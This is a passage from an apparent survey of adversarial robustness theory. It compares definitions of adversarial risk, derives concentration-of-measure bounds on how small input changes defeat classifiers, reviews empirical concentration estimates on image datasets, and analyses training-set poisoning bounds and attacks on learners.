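The argument for the error-region condition is that it counts an attack as successful only when the model makes a real mistake. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) raise the main objection in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*: one usually cannot measure the condition, because altered inputs come without labels. They chose the corrupted-instance condition, which needs only the label in the test set. They rejected prediction change because a network that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly robust. Still, prediction change needs no labels, so it is the only one of the three that an operator can check on the unlabeled inputs a deployed system receives.

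Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a risk is separate from estimating it. On this view, laboratories can go on measuring corrupted-instance risk as an approximation to error-region risk. At any budget, the two risks differ by at most the share of inputs whose true label can change within that budget, because the two conditions are identical on every other input. An evaluator who can argue that this share is small has a good estimate.

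The error-region condition also makes learning harder, because the learner has to be right about inputs that never occur naturally. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with two concepts, one that labels an input by its first bit and another by its second. In their distribution the first two bits are always equal, so no amount of data can distinguish the concepts. If an attacker flips one of these bits, the concepts give different labels, and whichever label the hypothesis assigns is wrong under one of them. For at least one of the concepts, the expected error-region risk at a budget of 1 is therefore at least 50%, although the ordinary risk can be zero.

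The argument extends to every concept class except trivial ones, which contain either a single function or two that differ on every input. For any other class, no learner can achieve low error-region risk under all distributions from a polynomial number of examples, even if the attacker can change only one bit. For monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution and similarly smooth ones, a polynomial number of examples is enough if the attacker's budget grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Under the uniform distribution, it is not enough if the budget grows faster. The error-region condition is therefore hard to meet, but the difficulty is real if attackers can submit such inputs.

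### Counting only new mistakes

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) propose a stricter condition. An altered input x′ counts as an error only if the hypothesis is right about the original input x, x′ has the same true label as x, and the hypothesis is wrong about x′. A reference classifier, such as human vision, supplies the true labels. Mistakes on unaltered inputs count toward the ordinary risk, so this version of adversarial risk measures only the errors that the attack adds.

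In the two-bit example, only 11 meets these requirements. Flipping its second bit gives 10, where the true label is still 1 but the hypothesis answers 0. The adversarial risk is therefore 25% at any budget of 1 or more, in addition to an ordinary risk of 25%. No attack can succeed from 00 or 01, because the hypothesis answers 1 only on 11, where 1 is correct.

An attack that meets this condition has indisputably succeeded, but the condition excludes some serious failures. The Find-S filter that blocks nothing would count as almost perfectly robust, because nearly every attack on it turns a legitimate email into spam. The stricter condition suits an attacker who has to preserve the meaning of a particular input, such as a given photograph or message, but not one who will accept any input on which the classifier fails.

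### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which some loss is unavoidable, however much data the learner has (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018). Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where η is a small constant. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but if η is 3/√d, their average predicts y with more than 99% accuracy.

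The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, which is tiny when d is large. This is enough to shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. For example, a classifier with 99% accuracy without an attack has at most 19% under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

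In most of the proof's altered examples, the strong feature still points to y, but the weak ones now point to −y. These altered examples are indistinguishable from unaltered examples with the label −y and a misleading strong feature. Such unaltered examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier that is 99% accurate overall must predict −y on at least four fifths of them. It therefore also predicts −y on at least four fifths of these altered examples, and Tsipras and colleagues count those predictions as errors because the original label was y.

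This last step is the corrupted-instance condition. If an input's true label is the one that inputs like it most often have, then −y is usually correct for the altered example, and the classifier has made no mistake. Suggala and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for Bayes-optimal classifiers, which give every input its most probable label and so have the lowest possible ordinary risk. If such a classifier is also the reference for their stricter condition, then minimizing ordinary risk plus any multiple of adversarial risk still yields a Bayes-optimal classifier, so robustness does not reduce accuracy.

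They also identify when the older definition makes accuracy and robustness conflict. There is no conflict if the most probable label never changes within the attack budget of any input, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. If every Bayes-optimal rule violates this margin condition, giving enough weight to adversarial risk makes the best classifier less accurate. In their simulation, two groups of points were separated by a gap of 2, and 30% of the labels in each group were random exceptions that no classifier could predict. Robust training kept the error at the minimum of 30% for attacks of size up to 1, which cannot cross the middle of the gap. With larger attacks, the error could rise.

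Suggala and colleagues call the conflict between accuracy and robustness an illusion, which goes too far. Tsipras and colleagues chose small changes because they expected people to ignore them. If people set the standard, the altered example still has the label y, and a classifier that predicts −y is wrong. Accuracy is then measured against the dataset's labels and robustness against human judgment, and one classifier may be unable to satisfy both. Suggala and colleagues themselves note that the trade-off returns when the reference classifier is not Bayes-optimal. The two groups therefore disagree more about whose labels are true than about mathematics.

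Ordinary training can be unsafe even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Suggala and colleagues describe data that lie in a few dimensions of a much larger space, where many classifiers are equally accurate. Ordinary training by gradient descent can find one that makes no errors on unaltered inputs but has an adversarial risk of at least 95%, even under their stricter definition.

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried to build the error-region idea into training. The usual objective compares the network's label probabilities at the altered input x′ with the true probabilities at the original input x. A network that had learned the true probabilities exactly would generally not minimize this objective. Their alternative, SCORE, compares both at x′, so the true probabilities do minimize it.

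Nobody knows the true probabilities around a training image, so Pang and colleagues cannot compute SCORE directly. They prove instead that, for any proper distance between probabilities,

|R_old − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R_old + C,

where R_old is the usual robust error and C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Reducing the old error reduces the upper limit on SCORE. But once the old error is below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit. In a one-dimensional example with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at that point while the old error continued to fall. Networks trained with a related objective reached the top ranks of RobustBench at the time. That is good evidence for the training method but weak evidence for the definition, since RobustBench itself compares answers with the original labels.

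### Small changes that alter the true label

The choice between the definitions matters because changes within the budget sometimes alter the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with changes that alter the true label but not the prediction, the same kind an attacker uses to beat the Find-S filter. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found a similar image of a different digit and moved the original toward it by at most 0.4 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labeled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. With a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

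They ran these images through a network proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network gave 96% of the automatic images their original label, but it agreed with people on 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof is correct, but it concerns the corrupted-instance condition, which a network can satisfy here by ignoring changes that lead people to give a different label. Networks trained to withstand larger changes did worse on these images, and every robust network did worse than an undefended one.

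A distance that places every input closer to all inputs with its own label than to any with a different label could solve the problem. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because with it one could classify any input by the label of its nearest labeled example.

A limit of 0.4 is large; the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that even at this smaller limit, about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. They made the images by running AutoAttack on their most robust network and showed them to people in a small study. A network that matched human judgment would therefore score only about 90% on this benchmark. The best model on RobustBench scores 75.28%, so altered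 labels probably explain less than half of its failures. But AutoAttack does not try to change the true label, so more than 10% of images probably have a neighbor within the limit whose true label differs.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the requirement that the true label stay the same but replaces the distance with a measure that depends on direction. In one of its examples, adding noise, blurring or strengthening the colors alters a photograph of a rose hip by the same ℓ∞ distance, 240/255, as turning it into another class. For each direction from the image toward a different class, the measure computes how far the change goes in that direction as a fraction of the distance to that class. The score is the largest of these fractions. Because the true boundaries between classes are unknown, the practical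 version estimates the directions from training images with other labels. It gives low scores to noise and blur and high scores to changes toward another class.

In text, changing one word can reverse the correct answer. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave 50 programming problems to six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made up to ten successive swaps of words such as "max" and "min". About 46% of the resulting programs still passed the tests for the original problem. Under the prediction-change definition, a model that repeats its old solution counts as robust, even though its answer is now wrong. Some of these failures may be due to contradictory prompts, because the function's descriptive name still matched the original task. With a neutral name, the pass rate on the original tests fell to 34%.

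## Why can small input changes defeat any imperfect classifier on some distributions?

Under the error-region condition, an attack succeeds by changing an input into one that the hypothesis misclassifies. For some distributions over many features, nearly every input is close to a misclassified one, no matter which inputs the hypothesis gets wrong. This is due to concentration of measure, a phenomenon in probability.

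### Expanding a set

If 10,000 fair coin tosses are recorded as a string of bits, the number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Let A be the set of strings with at most 5,000 ones, which contains just over half of all strings. A string with 5,080 ones is outside A, but flipping 80 of its ones to zeros brings it inside. Only about 0.1% of strings have more than 5,150 ones, so an attacker who can flip up to 150 bits, or 1.5% of the string, can bring about 99.9% of all strings into A. With 100 tosses, the standard deviation is 5, and the same result requires flipping about 15% of the string. For n tosses, the standard deviation is √n/2, which grows much more slowly than n, so the fraction of bits the attacker needs to flip shrinks as the string gets longer.

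The same is true of every other set containing at least half of the strings. In a concentrated space, nearly every point is close to any set of reasonable size.

Two definitions make this exact. The measure of a set is its probability under the distribution D. The b-expansion of a set A, written A_b, contains every point within distance b of A. The concentration function is then

α(b) = 1 − inf{Pr[A_b] : Pr[A] ≥ 1/2}.

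α(b) is the largest share of the distribution that can lie more than b away from a set of measure at least one half. For the 10,000 coin tosses, α(150) is about 0.1%.

The b-expansion E_b of the error region E is the set of inputs within b of a mistake, so Risk_b(h) = Pr[E_b]. For the toy spam filter, the 1-expansion contains 16 of the 32 strings, so the risk at budget 1 is 50%.

### From a small error to near-certain failure

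The concentration function applies only to sets of measure at least one half, and a useful classifier's error set is much smaller. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore apply the function to the set of inputs that are far from any error.

Let ε be the measure of the error set E, and choose a budget b₁ large enough that α(b₁) < ε. Suppose the risk at budget b₁ were at most one half. Then the set S of inputs farther than b₁ from every error would have measure at least one half, so its b₁-expansion would have measure at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − ε. The expansion and E would have a combined measure above 1, so they would overlap, and some error would lie within b₁ of a point in S. This contradicts the definition of S, so the risk at budget b₁ exceeds one half.

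E_b₁ has measure at least one half, so the concentration function applies to it. Expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂) of the distribution. The attacker therefore achieves a risk of at least 1 − α(b₂) with a total budget of b₁ + b₂.

The proof uses only the measure of the error region E, not its shape, the learner or the number of training examples, so the result applies to both a neural network and a five-line rule. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that E could also be any other set of undesirable inputs.

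Calculating how many changes are enough requires an upper bound on α. For n independent features with any individual distributions, a theorem of Michel Talagrand gives α(b) ≤ 2e^(−b²/n) under the Hamming distance. If n = 10,000 and the initial error is 1%, an adversary who can change 231 features raises the risk above 50%, and one who can change 462 raises it to 99%.

The same method limits average robustness. If α(b₁) < ε and α(b₂) ≤ 1 − ρ, the target-error robustness satisfies

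Rob_ρ(h) ≤ (1 − ε) · b₁ + ∫₀^b₂ α(z) dz.

The first term counts a distance of b₁ for every input that the hypothesis classifies correctly. The integral adds the extra distance for inputs farther than b₁ from an error, since at most a share α(z) of the distribution lies farther than b₁ + z from an error. For ordinary average robustness, ρ is 1, so b₂ must be large enough that α(b₂) is 0. In an unbounded space such a b₂ may not exist, and the bound is useful only if the integral stays finite as b₂ grows. With 10,000 independent features and an error of 1%, the two terms are about 229 and 177, so an attacker needs at most about 406 changes per input on average to make the classifier always fail.

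### Sharper numbers for random bits

These budgets are larger than necessary for uniformly random bits, where the sets known to expand most slowly are Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones. A classifier that must err on 1% of strings is therefore safest if its errors form such a ball. Diochnos and colleagues used this fact to calculate how much risk an attacker can always achieve.

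For n = 10,000, the strings with at most about 4,883 ones make up 1% of the total. Flipping 117 bits takes the attacker from 5,000 ones to this ball, so half of all strings are within reach. Flipping 234 bits puts 99% within reach. Any other error region of the same measure is at least as easy to reach. For large n, the number of flips that raises the risk from μ to μ′ is about

√n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2,

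where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Raising the risk from 1% to 50% takes about 1.17√n flips, and reaching 99% takes about 2.34√n.

| Bits in the input | Flips for 50% risk | Flips for 99% risk | Share of bits flipped for 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 74 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 117 | 234 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 370 | 740 | 0.7% |

Average robustness is also at most about 1.17√n for large n. An attacker can therefore make a classifier of 10,000-bit strings wrong every time by flipping about 117 bits on average, with more flips on some strings than on others. Diochnos and colleagues also prove slightly weaker bounds that hold for every n: 1.52√n flips for 50% risk, 3.04√n for 99%, and 1.53√n for average robustness. These bounds are of little use for very short inputs. With five bits, 1.52√n is 3.4, most of the string.

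Better accuracy helps little. By the same formula, cutting a classifier's error 10,000-fold, from 1% to one string in a million, only about doubles the number of flips an attacker needs to reach 50% risk, to about 238.

### Spheres, Gaussians and the choice of scale

The first theorems of this kind concerned continuous data. As Mahloujifar and colleagues recount, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed a classification problem on two high-dimensional spheres and proved that it was hard to learn robustly. The proof extends to any problem whose inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a similar result for Gaussian data, in which every coordinate is an independent normal variable. They used the prediction-change condition, but their argument also works for the error region.

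Both results rest on knowing which sets are hardest to expand. On the sphere these are round caps, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. For Gaussian data they are half-spaces, which consist of everything on one side of a flat boundary. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and distance is Euclidean, the inequality that Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, take as their starting point is

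Pr[E_b] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Pr[E]) + b).

An error of 1% therefore becomes a risk of at least 50% at a budget of 2.33, in any number of dimensions.

This budget is constant, the one for bits grows like √n, and other papers give bounds that shrink like 1/√n. The differences come from the units. A typical Gaussian input has length about √n, so dividing all the data by √n gives inputs of length about 1 and turns the constant budget into one that shrinks like 1/√n.

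| Data and distance | Typical size of an input | Budget for 50% risk | With n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian, Euclidean | √n | 2.33 | 2.33 out of 100 |
| Gaussian scaled to length 1, or unit sphere, Euclidean | 1 | 2.33/√n | 0.0233 out of 1 |
| Random bits, Hamming | n/2 ones | 1.17√n | 117 out of 5,000 |
| Random bits, share of positions changed | 1/2 | 1.17/√n | 0.0117 out of 0.5 |

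In every row, the attacker changes the input by about 2.3% of its typical size. Diochnos and colleagues quote the sphere and Gaussian results as √n for data of length about 1, but the informative bound on that scale is 1/√n. A bound of √n is trivial on the unit sphere for n ≥ 4, because no two points there are more than 2 apart.

Mahloujifar and colleagues state their general result for normal Lévy families, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy. Such a family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, whose concentration functions satisfy

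α_n(b) ≤ k₁ · e^(−k₂ · b² · n)

for fixed positive constants k₁ and k₂. Here the distance is scaled so that typical distances stay near 1. A budget just above

(√ln(k₁/ε) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂ · n)

then raises the risk from ε to at least 1 − γ. (The printed theorem puts both logarithms under a single root, which gives a smaller number, but its proof requires the sum of two roots.) Besides the spaces in the table, normal Lévy families include the solid cube and ball with uniform distributions, the rotations of n-dimensional space, and the orderings of n objects. The list is long enough that Mahloujifar and colleagues suspect most natural spaces belong on it.

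### What the argument requires

The theorem doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, because its error region is empty and can't expand. The theorem is also weak when the error is exponentially small. For example, a classifier of 10,000-bit strings that errs on one string reaches 50% risk only at a budget of 5,000 bit changes.

Shafahi and colleagues (2018) removed this requirement by using the prediction-change condition. As Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues restate the result in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question. An input from that class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance b of a different prediction, with probability at least

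1 − U · e^(−πb²) / (2πb),

where U is the highest value of the class's probability density. Suppose that ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so U is 10. At b = 1, at least 93% of inputs are vulnerable, although two random points in a 10,000-dimensional cube are typically about 41 apart. This applies even to a perfect classifier, although, as with the perfect spam filter, the attacker then causes no mistake. The result shows that the classes themselves lie close together in such a cube, which is hardly how anyone would describe photographs of cats and trucks.

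The distribution also has to be concentrated, and high dimension alone does not ensure this. Suppose all 10,000 bits of an input are copies of one coin toss. The input is then either all zeros or all ones, each with probability 1/2. An attacker must flip every bit to turn one into the other, so α(b) stays at 1/2 for every budget b below 10,000.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show what kind of data allows a robust classifier. They prove that if some classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at most δ at Euclidean budget b, then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nb). They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure tends to make robustness impossible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer word "localized". Localization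 is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same tiny region. It is sufficient if the regions are also far enough apart that an attacker can rarely cross from one to another.

One of their examples lies on the unit sphere, but the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues does not apply to it. In class 1, the angle between an input and a fixed point P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 radians. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at 0.1 radians separates the classes. An attacker who can move an input by 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of class 1 across the boundary, and almost none of class 2, because in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's surface is about 90 degrees from P. If the classes are equally common, the adversarial risk is about 5%. The risk can be this low because the density of class 1 has no upper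 limit near P, which makes bounds that depend on the highest density useless.

The choice of metric also matters. Under the Euclidean distance, a budget of 2.33 is tiny for Gaussian data with thousands of coordinates. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the same budget lets an attacker move every coordinate by 2.33 standard deviations. Yet Prescott and colleagues show that the guaranteed risk is no higher, because the classifier's errors may all depend on one coordinate, in which case changing the others doesn't help. In their example with 784 coordinates, an attacker who may shift every coordinate by one standard deviation is only guaranteed to raise a 5% error to about 26%. A real attacker may also face limits that no standard distance describes, such as a person looking at the image or a sender address that is hard to forge.

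The theorem proves that a nearby error exists but doesn't provide a fast way to find it. For a 10,000-bit string, more than 10^270 other strings differ from it in exactly 117 bits, far too many to search.

### Are real images concentrated?

Concentration does not force high adversarial risk on a dataset if some set contains, say, 5% of the images and its expansion contains few others. A classifier that erred exactly on that set would have 5% error and low adversarial risk. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such a set in MNIST and found a set containing 1% of the digits. The Euclidean distance to it, averaged over all the digits, is 6.59, more than four times the limit of 1.5 at which researchers have tested robust MNIST classifiers.

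Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method that, for ℓ∞ attacks, covers the densest clusters of images with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that the best region of this form approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, although their search is not guaranteed to find it. On CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, they found a region with 14.22% error and 29.21% adversarial risk. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues had a similar error, 12.70%, but an adversarial risk of 52.96%. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, the adversarial risks were much closer, 8.28% for the region and 10.70% for the network, which suggests that the network was close to the best possible.

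Prescott and colleagues undermined that suggestion by searching for half-spaces instead of boxes, choosing directions in which the images vary a lot. They first tested both methods on Gaussian data, where their method gave 84.18% and the correct answer was 84.13%. The older method found only regions that covered everything once expanded. On images, the new method's estimates were far lower than the older one's.

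| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Error without attack | Lowest risk found with boxes | Lowest risk found with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | about 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, an attack adds about 18 percentage points to the error of the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. The half-space estimate implies that concentration accounts for only about one of those points. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main reason classifiers for these datasets are vulnerable, and their numbers support this well.

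Despite these numbers, the better classifier may not be learnable, as Prescott and colleagues accept. It would have to classify every image outside the half-space correctly, including altered ones. The search also ignores labels, so the region it finds may not resemble the regions where trained classifiers make errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for understanding the limits of robustness.

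Another approach studies images produced by a generative model instead of real ones. Fawzi and colleagues considered generators that turn Gaussian vectors into images. Suppose that moving the vector by a distance of 1 never moves the image by more than L. If a classifier gets 1% of the generated images wrong, then at least half of the generated images are within 2.33L of one it misclassifies. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) uses trained generators to estimate limits on robustness for MNIST and ImageNet. These limits apply to the generated images, which may differ from real ones in ways that affect robustness.

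MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the theorems concern what happens as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made copies of seed photographs, food photographs, and images from ten AI generators at several resolutions. The seeds were from vegetables. They estimated the volume of each class by fitting a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the class varies. If the volume is e^(−λn), a constant λ means that it shrinks exponentially with n. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially. The estimate is rough because the researchers needed at least 30,000 images per class and produced most of them by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals.

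Such small volumes make the cube theorem useless for these images. The highest density U is at least e^(λn), so the bound gives no information unless the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds λ/π. With λ at 0.80, that threshold is about 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of about half the range from black to white. The actual attacks needed mean squared changes of roughly 0.0001 or less.

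Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. The researchers trained separate networks for each image size, with and without defenses, and measured the mean squared change that made a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for AI-generated images, even for the most robust network at each size. The number of pixels rose by a factor of 39, so the mean squared change would have fallen by the same factor if a fixed Euclidean distance were enough at every resolution, as in the cube theorem. It fell by less, so the Euclidean length of the change grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7. Dimension matters in practice, but the theorems do not explain how. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data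 or the design of the networks.

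## How was the same argument applied to training sets?

The theorem about altered inputs applies whenever an input is a long string of independent features. Learning theory usually assumes that training examples are independent, unlike the pixels of a photograph, so Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the same argument to a whole training set instead of a single input.

### A training set as one long string

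A training set is a string of m examples, and each example is one coordinate. If the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, the training set is a random point in a product space, meaning that its coordinates are independent. Replacing b examples moves this point by a Hamming distance of at most b.

Each training example counts as one coordinate, whether it is a five-bit email or a photograph with a million correlated pixels. The doubts about whether images are concentrated therefore don't affect the argument for training sets.

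The counterpart of the error region is the failure set F, which contains the training sets that lead to a bad result. F is well defined because a deterministic learner produces only one hypothesis from each training set. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider two kinds of bad result, a hypothesis with too high a risk and a mistake on one chosen input x. Let T be a random training set with correct labels, and let A(T) be the attacker's altered version.

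Adversarial confidence: Conf_A(ε) = Pr[Risk(L(A(T))) ≤ ε]

Chosen-instance error: Err_A(x) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], where h = L(A(T))

Without an attacker, the first probability is the confidence from the definition of PAC learning, and an attacker tries to lower it. The second is the probability that the learner gets x wrong, and an attacker tries to raise it. Both are over the random draw of the training set. For example, Find-S lets the spammer's email 11100 through if it still requires capitals or an attachment after training. The chance of this is 67% with five random examples and 0.9% with 40.

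An attacker has budget b if they never replace more than b examples, and average budget b if they replace at most b on average over random training sets. An attack is plausible if every example in the altered set has its correct label. The spammer's earlier replacement of 11110 with a second copy of 11101 was plausible, but labeling the empty string as spam was not.

### Making a rare failure almost certain

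For a product space, Talagrand's theorem gives

Pr[F_b] ≥ 1 − e^(−b²/m) / Pr[F].

Here F_b, the b-expansion of F, contains every training set that an attacker can turn into a failing one with at most b replacements. This inequality applies directly to small sets, so the proof needs only one expansion. The proof for altered inputs needed two because the concentration function applies only to sets of measure at least one half.

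Suppose that the learner misses its risk target ε with probability δ, so Pr[F] = δ, and that the attacker wants to reduce the confidence to γ. Setting e^(−b²/m)/δ equal to γ gives the budget

b = √(m · ln(1/(δγ))).

The attacker inspects the training set T and, if T is in F_b, replaces at most b examples to reach a set in F. Otherwise, the attacker leaves T unchanged. The learner can then meet its target only if T was outside F_b, which happens with probability at most γ. The attack is plausible because F contains only correctly labeled training sets. Unlike Kearns and Li's argument about malicious noise, this one needs no false labels and works for any distribution.

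If the training set has m = 10,000 examples and the learner fails 1% of the time, replacing 304 examples (about 3%) is enough to make it fail 99% of the time. With a million examples, replacing 3,035 (0.3%) is enough.

| Training examples | Budget for 99% failure | Average budget for certain failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96 (9.6%) | 48 (4.8%) |
| 10,000 | 304 (3.0%) | 152 (1.5%) |
| 100,000 | 960 (1.0%) | 480 (0.5%) |
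| 1,000,000 | 3,035 (0.3%) | 1,518 (0.15%) |

A more reliable learner is only slightly safer. If it fails one time in a million instead of one in a hundred, the attacker's budget for a training set of 10,000 examples rises from 304 to 430.

The last column describes an attacker who always moves to the nearest failing set, however far away it is. To limit the average distance a, Mahloujifar and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality, which covers any function that changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes. The distance from T to F is such a function. According to the inequality, it falls a or more below its mean with probability at most e^(−2a²/m). A training set in F has distance 0, which is exactly a below the mean, and such sets have probability δ. Therefore δ ≤ e^(−2a²/m), which gives

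a ≤ √(m · ln(1/δ) / 2).

The average budget is smaller because a fixed budget also has to cover training sets unusually far from F. With 10,000 examples, the mean distance from F is at most 152. By the same inequality, at most 1% of training sets have distances more than 152 above the mean, so a fixed budget of 304 covers the other 99%.

For an attack on a single input x, the only change is that the failure set now contains the training sets from which the learner gets x wrong. If the learner mislabels x 1% of the time when trained on honest data, 304 replacements again raise this to 99%. The printed theorem for this case gives an average budget of √(m · ln(1/ε)), where ε is the initial chosen-instance error. That is 215 replacements, but the proof gives 152. In the conference version of the paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues merge the two results into one theorem that covers any bad property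 of the hypothesis and has the smaller average budget.

The confidence result shows that an attacker can make failures frequent, but the failures may not be severe. Suppose ε is the 99th percentile of the learner's risk on honest data. With 304 replacements, the attacker can make almost every training run as bad as the worst 1%, which may be only slightly worse than a typical run. The theorem is therefore compatible with guarantees of low risk under poisoning.

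### Where the theorem gives little or nothing

The budget grows like √m only if the initial failure probability stays the same or falls slowly as m grows. For Find-S and the email 11100, that probability falls exponentially. To get this email through, the attacker replaces either every spam example without capitals or every spam example without an attachment. With 40 training examples, this takes about four replacements on average. With 10,000, it takes about 1,240, or 12% of the data, because each of these two groups makes up one-eighth of the examples.

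This is consistent with the theorem. The chance that Find-S would make this mistake after training on 10,000 unpoisoned examples is below 10^−579, and for such a small probability the bound on the average budget is 2,583 replacements. A learner that almost never fails on a particular input can be hard to poison on that input.

The learner must also be deterministic. A learner that ignores its data and labels x by tossing a coin has a chosen-instance error of 50%, and altering the data cannot change that. For randomized learners, the theorem still covers any event that depends only on the training set, such as the event that a learner trained on this set has more than a 10% chance of mislabeling x.

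The attacker needs to see the entire training set before changing any of it, so the attack doesn't work on a system that learns from each example as it arrives. The proof also shows only that a failing training set is nearby, not how to find it. There are more than 10^580 ways to choose which 304 of 10,000 examples to replace, before choosing the replacements.

### Attackers with access to random examples

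An older kind of attack avoids both difficulties but achieves much less. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, studied an attacker who sees the examples one at a time and gets the chance to change each with independent probability p. The attacker knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. The model is the same as malicious noise, except that the attacker must use correct labels.

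They prove that a polynomial-time attack of this kind can raise a deterministic learner's failure probability from δ to about

δ + p(δ − δ²)/(1 + pδ − p).

The attacker estimates the risk by sampling to stay within polynomial time, and the guarantee is for a risk target 1% lower. The gain is roughly proportional to p when p is small. If δ is 1% and p is 3%, the new failure probability is about 1.03%. An attacker who replaces the same share of the data but chooses which examples to replace can raise it to 99%.

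Find-S shows why the choice matters so much. It drops the requirement for capitals after a single spam email without them, so the attacker has to remove every such email. An attacker with access to a random 3% of the examples will miss nearly all of these emails.

Random access is too weak to prevent PAC learning. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider realizable problems in which, given enough honest data, any hypothesis that fits all the examples probably has low risk. These problems remain learnable under p-tampering for every p below 1. The attacker can't change about (1 − p)m of the m training examples, and these form an honest sample. The replacements are also correctly labeled, so some hypothesis fits the entire training set. Any such hypothesis also fits the honest sample.

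The same proof works if the attacker chooses which positions to change before seeing the examples there, but it fails if the attacker can look first. Suppose there are 20 equally likely inputs, any labeling of them is possible, and the attacker may replace 10% of the examples. Replacing every occurrence of one input typically uses about half of this budget. The learner then has to guess that input's label, however large the training set is, and a wrong guess gives a risk of 5%.

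### Finding the replacements efficiently

Many cryptographic codes are secure only because attackers have limited computing power. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether the same limit could protect learners. They found a polynomial-time poisoning attack that works against any deterministic polynomial-time learner that already fails often enough.

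They adapted a method for attacking coin-tossing protocols, in which several parties each send a message to produce a shared random bit. The attacker goes through the training examples in order and keeps track of the probability that the learner will fail if all the remaining examples are honest. To estimate this probability, the attacker completes the training set at random many times and runs the learner on each version. They replace an example in two cases:

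- Some replacement would raise the failure probability by at least τ.
- The actual example would lower the failure probability by at least τ.

In both cases they insert the replacement that raises it most, as far as they can tell. Otherwise, they keep the example.

The failure probability starts at μ and ends at either 0 or 1, because the complete training set determines whether the learner fails. Each replacement raises the probability by at least about τ compared with doing nothing, so the attacker makes at most about 1/τ replacements on average. Each example the attacker keeps changes the probability by less than τ, and on average does not lower it. Together, these small changes rarely lower the probability by more than a few times τ√m. If τ is small enough compared with μ/√m, they are unlikely to bring it down to 0, so the learner will probably fail.

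To raise the failure probability from μ to ρ, this attack needs an average budget of at most

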